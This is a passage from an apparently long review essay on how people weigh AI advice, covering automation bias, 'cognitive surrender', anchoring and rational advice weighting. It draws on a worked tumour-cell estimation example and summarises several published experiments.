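A pathologist who takes the system's answer as their own should give a final estimate of 80%. The average can still be 60%, as in the clinic where one pathologist in three copies the system and the others keep their own 50%. If a share c of pathologists copy the system, the mean is 50 + 30c and the average pull is c. So Logg and colleagues' figure of 0.45 for advice labeled as coming from an algorithm would also result if 45% of people adopted the advice and the rest ignored it.

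Researchers can use the spread of the answers to distinguish copying from compromise. Suppose the pathologists' unaided estimates average 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a random third of the pathologists copy the system.

| What the pathologists do | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Work without advice | 50% | 10 points |
| All move a third of the way to 80% | 60% | 6.7 points |
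| A third copy 80%, the rest ignore it | 60% | 16.3 points |

Compromise brings everyone's answers closer together, while copying splits the group into people who answer 80% and people who answer around 50%. The same pathologist might also copy the system on some slides and ignore it on others, so researchers would need to look at each answer as well as each person's average.

But a cluster of answers at 80% would show only that people adopted the advice, not whether they did so deliberately or without noticing.

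Attribute substitution can also lead one person to answer 60%. Kahneman describes how someone might correct a first impression of Tom W. by remembering that the larger fields have many more students and adjusting the rankings. A pathologist might likewise start with the system's 80%, notice a lot of normal tissue on the slide and come down to 60%. Substitution then supplies the starting value, and insufficient adjustment explains where the pathologist stops. Attribute substitution therefore makes a distinctive prediction only when the pathologist's monitoring fails completely.

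### From automation bias to cognitive surrender

The idea that a machine's output can replace thinking is older than Kahneman and Frederick's definition of attribute substitution. In 1996, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described automation bias, in which people use automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing. In their account, the cues replace the process of finding and weighing information, which someone can skip without confusing one attribute with another.

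Automation bias includes errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Omission errors fit the strict definition of substitution quite well, because "Is anything wrong with this aircraft?" and "Has an alarm sounded?" are about different attributes, and the second question is far easier to answer.

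Shaw and Nave see cognitive surrender as a broader tendency than these errors, in which people stop deliberating and depend on the system. They think people may not know when or why they have deferred, and may come to believe that the AI's reasoning is their own. This resembles attribute substitution, where people answer an easier question without noticing, though Shaw and Nave's definition doesn't require people to be unaware.

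They ran three preregistered experiments, with 1,372 people and 9,593 answers in total. Participants solved seven puzzles from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses questions with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10.

Shaw and Nave built an AI assistant based on GPT-4o into the survey, and people with access to it could choose whether to consult it. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 121 people worked without the assistant and 238 had access to it.

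| Condition | Puzzles on which people consulted the assistant | Consulted puzzles on which they gave its answer | Correct answers on all puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | – | 45.8% |
| Assistant gives the right answer | 54.4% | 92.7% | 71.0% |
| Assistant gives the wrong answer | 52.8% | 79.8% | 31.5% |

People who consulted the assistant clearly tended to report its answer, but 79.8% is too high an estimate of how often it misled them. The assistant gave the wrong answer that people already find tempting, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. So many of those who agreed with the assistant would probably have made the same mistake without it.

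The overall accuracy figures give a better estimate. Accuracy fell by 14.3 points when the assistant was wrong, but people consulted it on only 52.8% of those puzzles. If the assistant made no difference when people ignored it, the whole drop came from the puzzles on which they consulted it:

14.3 / 0.528 ≈ 27 points

The same calculation for the right answers gives a gain of about 46 points (25.2 / 0.544). Consulting the assistant therefore had a large effect in both directions, but its wrong answers turned a would-be correct answer into a wrong one about a third as often as the follow rate suggests.

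The best evidence that people failed to notice the switch is their confidence. At the end of the first experiment, people with the assistant rated their confidence in their answers at 77.0% on average, and people without it at 65.3%. Confidence did not reliably fall as the assistant gave more wrong answers. We would expect these results if people mistook the assistant's answers for their own reasoning, but also if they knew they had copied the answers and thought a chatbot was good at puzzles.

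People who reported more trust in AI were much more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a short test of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) were much less likely to. The trust result suggests that how competent the system seems affects whether people follow it, but it doesn't show whether they relied on that impression instead of thinking about the puzzle.

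One later experiment added time pressure, and another paid people for correct answers and gave them feedback on each puzzle. These changes affected how well people did overall, but a faulty assistant still lowered accuracy. Shaw and Nave conclude that payment and feedback may partly reduce surrender, which suggests that some people had been able to check all along. Feedback is useful because it tells people directly that something has gone wrong, but the experiment combined it with payment, so it can't show how much of the reduction came from feedback.

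### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave measured whether people's answers were right, not whether they declined to answer. Someone who substitutes the system's answer for their own should rarely decline, because the easier question always has an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, July 2026) reports five experiments on declining to answer, with 3,132 people. Four were preregistered and one was a direct replication.

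Marcoccia and colleagues asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them decline to answer any question. The researchers chose details that online text was unlikely to mention, and the AI model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got the questions wrong almost every time.

In the first experiment, people without AI advice declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% among those who could ask the AI. Because the AI sometimes failed to respond, the replication used wrong answers that the model had generated earlier. In the replication, people declined to answer 44% of the questions without AI advice and 3% with it.

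The remaining experiments tested whether money would restore people's caution. Half of the participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. These participants saw the rule only at the start of the second experiment, but in the third and fourth they also saw a reminder at every question. In the fourth, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

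| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2: AI on request, rule stated once | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3: AI on request, reminders | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4: AI shown automatically, reminders | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

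Payment made people somewhat more independent of the AI. They asked for its advice less often and gave more correct answers. In the third experiment, they asked on 4.5 questions instead of 5.3. With reminders, they also declined about 6 points more often. But people with AI advice still declined far less often than people without it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would have less effect on declining when AI was available, but found no reliable evidence of this in any of the three experiments.

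Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 50%. In the second experiment, paid participants with AI advice answered 17% of the questions correctly and declined 2%, so they got about 81% wrong. They lost an average of 6.4 cents per question, or 38 cents over six questions, and would have lost nothing by declining every time.

The same people rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average. If they had had a 73.5% chance of being right, each answer would have gained them an average of 4.7 cents. Their behaviour fitted their beliefs, so their mistake was a false belief that the AI knew the answers, not a failure to think. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool can't explain the results, because the tool was unreliable. But people can act only on how reliable they think a tool is, and they may have had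 good experiences with similar tools.

The drop in "I don't know" answers is therefore weaker evidence of substitution than it seems. Someone who has just read that the uniform is red has some evidence that they lacked before, so they have less reason to decline. Even a person weighing the advice carefully would decline less often.

In the second experiment, without payment, AI advice lowered the share of declined questions by 16 percentage points and the share of correct answers by 18. So at least some people who would have answered correctly without the advice gave a wrong answer with it. Attribute substitution does not easily explain these cases if the correct answer would have come to mind easily, because the account applies to questions that are hard for the person answering them. It explains them better if people would have reached the correct answer only by a hesitant guess.

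Selective accessibility could explain the same answers, because someone who reads "red" might picture the players in red shirts and then believe they remember it. We can't tell from the answers alone whether people copied the advice or formed a false memory. There is no scale from one colour to another, so nobody can adjust partway.

Marcoccia and colleagues also leave the mechanism open. They suggest that people may trust the AI, that having an answer available may make people see less downside in committing to one, or that a fluent answer may suppress the uncertainty that would otherwise make them pause. Trust and fluency correspond to two of the easier questions people might be answering, but the experiments varied neither. In the fourth experiment, the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, and people still almost never declined, so the effect doesn't depend on a deliberate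 request for help. That fits the idea that people switch to an easier question without noticing better than the earlier designs do.

### Choosing not to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, explain overreliance as a choice. People can do the task themselves, check the AI's answer or simply accept it, and they weigh the effort of each option against its benefits. If they instead copied AI answers without noticing, paying them should help only by making them more vigilant.

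The pathologist's case shows how this works. Suppose that counting the cells takes 10 minutes, checking the ones the system has marked takes 4, and either method always gives the right answer. The system is wrong on one slide in five, and a wrong estimate does as much harm as 30 minutes of wasted work. Accepting the system's estimate takes no time but costs 0.2 × 30, or 6 minutes, on average. These are the costs when the details change:

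| Situation | Count the cells | Check the system | Accept the estimate | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear markings | 10 | 4 | 6 | Check |
| Confusing markings | 10 | 8 | 6 | Accept |
| Confusing markings, errors twice as harmful | 10 | 8 | 12 | Check |
| Easy slide, clear markings | 3 | 4 | 6 | Count |

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this reasoning in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw an explanation. In easy mazes, the explanation did not change how often people accepted wrong answers. In harder mazes, which took more effort to solve alone, people who saw an explanation accepted fewer wrong answers. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced overreliance more.

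In another study, with 114 people, overreliance fell as the payment for a correct answer rose. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on an explanation when it was easy to understand and when the maze was hard.

These results are hard to explain with the strictest form of attribute substitution. Someone who has unknowingly replaced "Where is the exit?" with "Which exit did the AI choose?" already has an answer, and has no reason to care how easy the explanation is to check. The effect of payment is weaker evidence against this form, because Kahneman also expects people to catch more substitutions when they monitor their judgments more closely. Marcoccia and colleagues cite Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who found that people made fewer errors of commission when they were accountable for accuracy. That could also reflect either closer monitoring or a decision to put in more effort.

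Even if overreliance is a choice, people may not be aware of making it. Vasconcelos and colleagues write that people weigh these costs and benefits subconsciously. A pathologist could develop a habit of accepting estimates when checking is tedious, without deciding to, and then not notice that the habit produced the answer. Weighing costs and benefits would explain when the pathologist stops checking, and not noticing the habit would explain why they regard the 80% as their own estimate.

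Some reliance on AI does look fully deliberate. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) analysed 3.2 million interactions with an online mathematics platform over ten years. After the release of ChatGPT, college students' time on word problems, which they could paste into a chatbot, fell by 26.9% over eleven quarters relative to their time on interactive graph problems. In separate placement tests, time on word problems also fell relative to graph problems, but only when students were unsupervised.

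Rismanchian and colleagues call this an indicator of cognitive surrender, although they inferred chatbot use from the timing rather than observing it. If they are right about the cause, students who use a chatbot only when nobody is watching are doing so knowingly. This stretches the term to cover knowing delegation, which Kahneman's definition excludes.

An experiment could separate the two more directly by withdrawing the advice after people have answered. Once the pathologist has written down 80%, the researcher would say that the system's figure belonged to a different slide and ask for a new estimate without showing the slide again. A pathologist who had knowingly deferred would drop the 80% and use their own impression, or say that they had none. One who had mistaken the 80% for their own judgment would see little reason to change it. The researcher would also need to give the same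 advice to another group and ask them to list what they remembered from the slide, because a pathologist who had found evidence for 80% would also keep that estimate.

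## When following AI advice is reasonable

A pathologist who raises an estimate from 50% to 60% after seeing the system's estimate of 80% may be acting reasonably. Insufficient adjustment, selective accessibility and attribute substitution all explain the change whether or not the 80% is good evidence about the slide. If it is good evidence, someone who weighed it perfectly would also move toward it, by an amount that depends on how accurate the system is.

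### How much weight advice deserves

Suppose the pathologist and the system are both right on average, but their estimates scatter around the truth and their errors are unrelated. The error variance, which is the average squared error, measures this scatter. If the pathologist gives the advice a weight of w and their own estimate the rest, the final answer is

final judgment = (1 − w) × unaided judgment + w × advice

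and its error variance is

(1 − w)² × own error variance + w² × AI error variance

As w rises, the left-hand term shrinks and the right-hand term grows. The total is smallest where the two changes cancel out, which happens when

w = own error variance / (own error variance + AI error variance)

A rational judge would give the AI's advice this weight, w. If the system is as accurate as the pathologist, w is 1/2. If its error variance is twice the pathologist's, w is 1/(1 + 2), or 1/3, and an unbiased pathologist would move from 50% to 50 + 1/3 × 30 = 60%.

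Weights that are somewhat wrong do little damage. If the pathologist's error variance is 100 and the system's is 200, these are the results:

| Weight on the advice | Answer | Error variance of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore it) | 50% | 100 |
| 1/3 (best) | 60% | 67 |
| 1/2 (average the two) | 65% | 75 |
| 2/3 | 70% | 100 |
| 1 (copy it) | 80% | 200 |

Any weight between 0 and 2/3 on the system's advice beats working alone, even though the system is the worse judge. In *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, Bednarik and Schultze (2015) analysed what happens when people misjudge how much better or worse their adviser is. Over a sizeable range of such errors, weighting the two estimates still beat averaging them, and its advantage over choosing one of them was larger.

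The formula changes if the pathologist and the system tend to make the same mistakes, for example because poor staining misleads both. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the best weight on the advice in this example falls from 0.33 to about 0.18, and the best answer is 55.5%. With a correlation of 0.71, the weight is 0 and the pathologist should stay at 50%. An experimenter therefore can't tell whether an answer of 60% is ideal or clear overreliance without knowing how the errors are related.

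The formula also offers a simple explanation for why hurried pathologists relied more on the AI in the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues. If the spread of the experts' errors grew in proportion to their average unaided error (13.6 points without the countdown, 15.3 with it), the countdown raised their error variance by a factor of (15.3/13.6)², or about 1.27. An expert who correctly gave the AI a weight of 0.48 without the countdown should then give it 0.54 with the countdown. Rosbach and colleagues measured these same two weights. The close match is partly luck, since the calculation assumes that the AI was equally accurate on both sets of images and that its errors were unrelated to the experts'. Still, a rational expert would rely more on the AI when hurried, even if the countdown did not cut short any adjustment away from its advice.

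### When to accept a yes or no

For yes-or-no decisions, the rational rule compares the AI's accuracy with the person's own confidence. Suppose an AI predicts whether students will pass a class and is 85% accurate, both for those who pass and for those who fail. It then predicts "fail" 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, times as often for a student who will fail as for one who will pass. A person who sees "fail" should therefore agree unless everything else they know favours "pass" by more than 5.7 to 1, which means they would have been more than 85% sure of "pass" without the AI.

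At an accuracy of 58.3%, the bar drops to 0.583/0.417, or 1.4 to 1. These two figures are the stated and the actual accuracy of the advice in Rastogi and colleagues' first experiment. Someone whose own evidence favours "pass" by 3 to 1 should respond to a prediction of "fail" like this:

| Accuracy the person believes in | Bar for overruling "fail" | Odds of "pass" after the advice | Best answer |
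|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 5.7 to 1 | 3/5.7 = 0.53 | Fail |
| 58.3% | 1.4 to 1 | 3/1.4 = 2.1 | Pass |

If the student passes, the experimenter records anchoring, even though the person reasoned correctly from what they had read. This would greatly inflate Rastogi and colleagues' measure of bias, the exponent β on the AI's output. Someone who fully trusts the 85% figure treats the advice as 5.7 to 1 evidence when it is really worth 1.4 to 1. Since 1.4 to the power of 5.2 is about 5.7, an analyst who knew only the true accuracy would estimate a β of 5.2 for a person with no bias.

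### Collins's objection

Collins objects to the term "anchoring bias" because the experimenters supplied the 85% accuracy figure and chose the practice cases to make it look true. He is reluctant to call people biased for acting on it, and thinks the AI's prediction is better described as a prior, a starting belief whose strength came from the accuracy claim. In experimental economics, where researchers may not deceive participants, believing the claim would be the obvious thing to do.

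He also argues that nobody who used the AI's advice could have passed Rastogi and colleagues' test for bias. They compared people who saw the AI's predictions with people who worked alone, on the cases where the AI was wrong. To match the unaided group, people would have had to ignore the AI entirely. On the cases where the AI was right, the groups with advice did much better, and these gains roughly offset their losses on the other cases.

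The objection shows that agreeing with the AI could have been reasonable, but not that participants agreed for good reasons. Nobody recorded how strong each person's own evidence was, so we can't check whether the people who agreed had evidence below the 5.7 to 1 threshold. Some may have been nearly certain that the student would pass and followed the AI anyway.

Collins's other claim is that people more often follow good models too little. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) provides a way to calculate what that costs, by treating advice-taking as a problem of telling right advice from wrong. *Beyond AI advice* assumes that people stick with their answer when the AI agrees with it. When it disagrees, they switch to right advice at one rate (the hit rate) and to wrong advice at another (the false alarm rate):

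accuracy = share of cases where both are right + share where only the person is right × (1 − false alarm rate) + share where only the AI is right × hit rate

Take a person who is right 62% of the time alone, about the unaided rate in the student task, and an AI whose errors are unrelated to theirs:

| AI accuracy | Switches to 40% of right and wrong advice | Switches to 80% of right and wrong advice | Switches to 80% of right and 40% of wrong advice |
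|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 61.2% | 60.4% | 70.3% |
| 85% | 71.2% | 80.4% | 84.1% |

When the AI is 60% accurate, how often people follow its advice hardly matters, which fits Collins's observation that accuracy was about the same in every group. If the AI had been 85% accurate, a person reluctant to switch would have lost 9 points. Only the ability to tell right advice from wrong helps at both accuracy levels.

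A fair amount of evidence suggests that people underuse advice. Logg and colleagues note that someone advised by one randomly chosen person should generally average the advice with their own estimate, giving each a weight of 50%, but that people typically move only 30–35% of the way toward the advice. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists two explanations. People may anchor on their own first estimate, or they may trust it more because they know their own reasons and not the adviser's.

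Professionals underuse AI advice too. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists who judged X-rays with AI assistance gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own beliefs. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reports that they called this automation neglect. In the model that fitted the radiologists best, they also overlooked the overlap between the AI's information and their own. By itself, that mistake would lead them to give the advice too much weight, because overlapping advice deserves less.

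Collins supports his claim with data from Dietvorst and colleagues (2018), who let people modify an algorithm's forecasts. People who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points did about as well as the unmodified algorithm, and people who could change ten forecasts as they liked did worse. He also cites a meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes from 106 studies, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). People working with AI usually did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, though in creative tasks the combination more often did better.

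The meta-analysis is weaker evidence that people underuse AI advice than Collins implies. A human-AI combination can do worse than the better of the two alone either because people overrule a more accurate AI too often or because they defer too often to a less accurate one, and the overall average mixes both cases.

Advice can help people even when they use it imperfectly. In the forecasting tasks of *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people's average error fell by between 34% and 41% after they saw advice. The estimated weight they gave a personal AI's advice was 0.55, or 0.41 with the usual weight-on-advice measure. By either figure, they kept much of their own forecast, and moving towards the advice was clearly reasonable.

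### Do people weigh advice as Bayes' rule requires?

When nobody knows how accurate an AI is, there is no single rational weight for its advice against which to compare the weight people give it. Kovach and colleagues studied that situation with 377 people, who judged from photographs whether someone was over 21. Participants gave a probability, saw an AI message that the person was "more likely" over or under 21, and could then revise their estimate. Half learned nothing about the AI. The rest read how accurate it was and how often it gave each message for people over 21 and for people under 21.

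On average, people moved 7 percentage points towards the recommendation, but not in the pattern that multiplying odds would produce. If the message "over 21" is worth 3 to 1, someone at 50% should move to 75%, while someone at 5% should move only to about 14%. Instead, people moved most when the advice contradicted a firm belief. When they already thought the person was probably over 21 (above about 62%), a message agreeing with them changed almost nothing, although it should have made them surer. Both groups showed these patterns, so the missing accuracy figures can't be the whole cause.

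A different rule fitted the averages better than the Bayesian one. Under this rule, people look for the belief closest to their own that is consistent with the message, then move part of the way there. This resembles the adjustment loop with the person's own judgment as the starting point, since someone whose belief is already consistent with the message doesn't move. Kovach and colleagues caution that a good fit doesn't identify the mental process, but their results suggest that people can treat AI advice as informative without weighing it as a rational judge would.

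### Advice that people know is worthless

The best reply to Collins is that advice with no information in it, such as a number unrelated to the question, should get a weight of 0. If people know this and still move towards the number, trust in its accuracy can't be the reason.

In *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017) report four experiments in which they introduced the advice as useless. People still moved their estimates towards it, even after the researchers controlled for how much people intended to use it. The researchers attribute this effect to anchoring and report that it did not depend on the quality of the advice.

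A defender of the information account could say, with some truth, that participants didn't believe the advice was useless. In his dissertation, *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge*, Schultze (2010) found that people failed to discount numbers completely even when the numbers supposedly came from a random generator and had no validity. He attributes this partly to people misjudging the numbers' validity and partly to selective accessibility, in which people test whether a number could be right and recall knowledge that fits it. If he is right, misplaced trust contributes to the results of even the cleanest-looking tests of anchoring.

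Hütter and Fiedler (2019), in *Advice taking under uncertainty*, presented the same information either as advice or as an arbitrary anchor. Across four experiments, people gave the anchors less weight than the advice, but the anchors still moved their final judgments. People's confidence changed more when they used the advice more, but it was unrelated to how much they used the anchors. This suggests that people were influenced by the anchors even though they did not regard them as informative.

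Openly random recommendations also sway choices. *Beyond social influence* (Arroyos-Calvera, Lohse and McDonald, 2024) reports two online experiments with 1,280 participants, most of whom chose between ways of dividing money and between lotteries. Some saw a recommendation from a computer that they were told was equally likely to recommend either option. Others saw one based on what earlier participants had chosen. In the money-sharing tasks, both kinds shifted choices by about 5 to 10 percentage points. Recommending the riskier lottery reduced choices of the safer one by 6 to 11 points. With few exceptions, the random recommendations influenced choices as much as the informative ones.

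Anchoring alone does not explain this effect. An anchor should pull people towards whatever option it names, but in the first two experiments people mostly followed random recommendations to share fairly and not recommendations to be selfish. In a follow-up with 481 people, calling a random pick a "recommendation" had more effect than highlighting the same option. People may feel that they ought to follow recommendations, or welcome the excuse they provide. The tasks also had no right answer, so a participant who was indifferent between two lotteries lost nothing by letting the computer choose. This doesn't justify a pathologist letting a random number decide the tumour cell percentage, because that percentage has a right answer.

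Worthless advice therefore seems to exert a real pull, but a smaller one than advice that people take seriously. That is compatible with Collins's view that people underuse good models. Suppose people deliberately give advice half the weight it deserves, and anchoring adds 0.1 whatever its quality (both figures are invented):

| Weight the advice deserves | Deliberate weight | Total pull | Result |
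|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | Too much |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Right |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.35 | Too little |
| 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.55 | Too little |

The same people overuse worthless advice and underuse excellent advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022), which covers 129 datasets, reports a similarly narrow range of responses. People moved 32% of the way to advisers whose descriptions suggested low quality, 37% to neutral ones and 48% to those who sounded good. By the formula, 32% is right for an adviser with about 2.1 times the person's own error variance and 48% for one with 1.1 times, but real advisers differ in accuracy far more than that.

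An experiment on an AI system could measure how much of its pull comes from anchoring and how much from people's beliefs about the system. One group would see the system's estimates labeled as AI output, and another would see the same numbers described as random. If the pull were 0.45 in the first group and 0.10 in the second, most of the first group's pull would come from beliefs about the system. This split would be rough, since people who are told a number is random may deliberately steer away from it, making the anchoring part look too small.

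People's reliance on advice is consistent from question to question, unlike their susceptibility to anchors. This is another sign that advice-taking is more than anchoring. In *Assimilation to External Cues*, Rebholz, Röseler and Groß found this contrast in data from three published experiments with 344 people in total. People may have a settled policy on how much to listen to others but none on stray numbers. The experiments also differed in other ways, though Rebholz and colleagues think those differences can't fully explain the contrast.

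### The same number with a different label

If only the number itself influenced people, it wouldn't matter who they thought had produced it. Researchers have tested this by changing only the source label, and the direction of their results has changed over the years.

Logg and colleagues found that people gave the same estimate more weight when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. Researchers who were asked to predict the result of one of the experiments expected the opposite. The preference for algorithms weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. Earlier studies had found resistance to algorithms. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* describes evidence that people moved less towards the same information when they thought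 it was statistical than when they thought it was human, and Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed in 2015 that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes.

Both weights in the photograph experiment, 0.45 for the algorithm label and 0.30 for the human one, were probably too low. The advice of 163 pounds was the average of 415 people's guesses. If those guesses were as accurate as the participant's own and their errors were unrelated, the average had 1/415 of the participant's error variance and should have received a weight of 415/416. Guesses about one photograph will share some errors, but the advice was only a pound off. Participants didn't know how many people the estimate came from, so they had some reason to doubt it. Those who saw the algorithm label moved further toward the advice, which brought them closer to the correct answer.

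In the same year, Hütter and Fiedler found no difference between a human and a computer source. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, then ran three larger preregistered experiments in which 1,500 participants estimated the number of people in a photograph. The advice came either from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or from the average guess of 5,000 people. In the first experiment, where the advice was always exactly right, participants gave it about 0.11 more weight when it was labelled as the algorithm's, and another 0.04 on hard photographs. In the second, where everyone saw both labels, participants reliably preferred the algorithm only on hard photographs.

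People also relied more on both sources when the photographs were harder. A rational judge would do the same, because a harder question raises the person's own error variance. In the third experiment, half of the advice was twice the true number. People gave this bad advice less weight than good advice, by 0.11 for the crowd and by more than 0.14 for the algorithm. They were evidently checking the advice against the photograph to some extent, which is hard to explain if they adopted it without thinking.

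*Trusting the AI rather than the expert?* (Wunderlich, Reis and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework by Qin and colleagues that tries to reconcile conflicting results on whether people prefer advice from algorithms or humans. In this framework, people prefer an algorithm only if they think it is more capable than a human at the task and see no need for advice tailored to the individual. Counting heads in a photograph meets both conditions, but choosing a treatment for a patient may not.

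Label experiments don't explain the part of the pull that both labels share. In Logg and colleagues' experiment, participants gave the advice a weight of 0.30 under the human label, which could reflect reasonable use of a crowd's estimate, anchoring on 163, or both.

### Overreliance as base-rate neglect

Even people who know exactly how reliable a system is may overrate its answer by forgetting how common the thing it detects is. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, propose that many cases of overreliance are instances of this error, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. They write Bayes' rule with two standard measures of a system's performance. Recall is the share of real cases that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of other cases that it flags by mistake:

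probability after a flag = recall × base rate / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose a system flags samples with too few tumour cells for sequencing, and 5% of samples have too few. It catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The probability that a flagged sample really is unsuitable is

0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.14 ≈ 32%

A pathologist who neglects the base rate, treating suitable and unsuitable samples as equally common, would estimate a 90% chance that the sample is unsuitable. They would reject it when they should probably accept it.

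Mikhaylova and colleagues suggest that people use the system's reliability in place of the probability they need. They cite research suggesting that people judging without aid replace "how likely is the outcome?" with "how good is the evidence?" Using reliability this way is attribute substitution. It fits Kahneman's definition better than copying a displayed number does, because a system's recall and its probability of being right are different quantities.

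Base-rate neglect can't explain overreliance in a task where the two outcomes are equally common, because ignoring the base rate there doesn't make judgments less accurate. It also can't easily explain why people accept an AI's wrong suggestion for the exit from a maze. Mikhaylova and colleagues want to count a person's other information about the case as part of the base rate, but someone who ignores what they can see on the slide is neglecting more than how common a condition is.

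In Rastogi and colleagues' equation, giving the AI too much weight raises β, the exponent on its output, while base-rate neglect lowers γ, the exponent on the prior. For the flagged sample, the prior odds of "unsuitable" are 1 to 19 and the AI's output multiplies them by 9, so the correct odds are 9 to 19. A γ of 0 changes them to 9 to 1, and a β of 2 changes them to 81 to 19, or about 4 to 1. Either error leads the pathologist to reject the sample. To tell the errors apart, an experimenter would have to vary how common unsuitable samples are while keeping the system's recall and false-positive rate the same. Pathologists with a γ of 0 would give the same answer at every base rate, while those with a high β would still become more willing to overrule the flag as unsuitable samples became rarer.

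## What the accounts predict about the size and direction of the pull

Pathologists who would estimate 50% on their own might answer 60% on average after seeing one piece of advice of 80%. Insufficient adjustment, selective accessibility, attribute substitution and rational weighting can all produce this result, so an experimenter can't tell from the average which is at work. The predictions of these four explanations differ when the advice is varied.

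### When the system says 95%

Suppose the system gives 95% instead of 80% for the same slide and the same pathologist. The last column of the table shows what economists call pass-through, which is how much of the extra 15 points reaches the pathologist's final answer.

| What the pathologists do | Answer to 80% | Answer to 95% | Pull at 95% | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Come down to the edge of what seems plausible | 60% | 60% | 0.22 | 0 |
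| Take five steps of 4 points | 60% | 75% | 0.56 | 1 |
| Notice three quarters high features, as before | 60% | 60% | 0.22 | 0 |
| A third copy the system, the rest ignore it | 60% (mean) | 65% (mean) | 0.33 | 1/3 |
| Give the advice its rational weight of 1/3 | 60% | 65% | 0.33 | 1/3 |

The two versions of insufficient adjustment differ most in their predictions, because the loop stops when an answer seems acceptable and the equation stops after a set number of steps. A pathologist who weighs the effort of each step against its benefit, as in the resource-rational argument, behaves more like the loop. With the same trade-off that led to 60% before, this pathologist would take nine steps from 95% and stop at 59%.

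The figure for selective accessibility assumes that 95% shifts recall exactly as much as 80% does. A more extreme number might bring more high features to mind, up to the limit of 70%.

Rational weighting gives 65% only if the pathologist trusts the system as much as before, and a large gap between their estimates is a reason to trust it less. If the pathologist's error variance is 100 and the system's is 200, the gap has a standard deviation of √300, or about 17 points. A gap of 30 points or more would arise by chance about 8% of the time, and one of 45 points or more about 1% of the time, so the pathologist should start to suspect that something has gone wrong on this slide. If they cut the system's weight to 0.22, the answer is 60%, the same as for someone who stops at the edge of the plausible range.

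*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) reports the closest test with AI advice, an experiment on pension portfolios. People received a recommendation after forming their own portfolio, and 81% of them revised it. A substantial part of the difference between recommendations, but not all of it, carried over to people's final portfolios. This is evidence against the equation with fixed steps, which predicts full pass-through. It also counts against everyone stopping at the edge of a plausible range, although the average would look the same if some people found both recommendations implausible and others accepted whichever they saw. A short rationale from the AI did not reliably change the average portfolio or the pass-through. Under selective accessibility, people build their answers from the evidence in front of them, so a rationale should have increased the advice's influence, though a short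 one may have contained little evidence.

Experiments without AI have varied the distance between the advice and a person's own estimate more systematically. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, reanalysed a 2015 study by Schultze and colleagues in which people estimated distances between European capitals and then saw advice. People gave less weight to advice that was very close to their own estimate or very far from it. The drop for distant advice fits explanations based on a plausible range, limited recall or falling trust, but not an explanation based on fixed steps, which predicts that the pull grows with distance.

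The recession anchors used by Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues show the same flattening. Anchors from 0% to 40% produced average estimates of about 43%. The estimates rose most for anchors between 40% and 55%, rose again more gently between 80% and 90%, and then levelled off. In an earlier round, the average estimates for anchors of 5% and 40% differed by only 3.5 points. Neither fixed steps nor copying by a constant share of people would produce such flat stretches. But people had no reason to think these anchors were informative, so these results are weak evidence of how often they would copy an AI system.

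### One cluster of answers or two peaks

In the table, copying and rational weighting both give a mean of 65%, but copying produces peaks at 95% and around 50%, while rational weighting produces one cluster around 65%.

Himmelstein and Budescu describe a model that separates these possibilities. A person first chooses to decline the advice (a pull of 0), adopt it (a pull of 1) or compromise. Only those who compromise then decide how far to move. The average pull is

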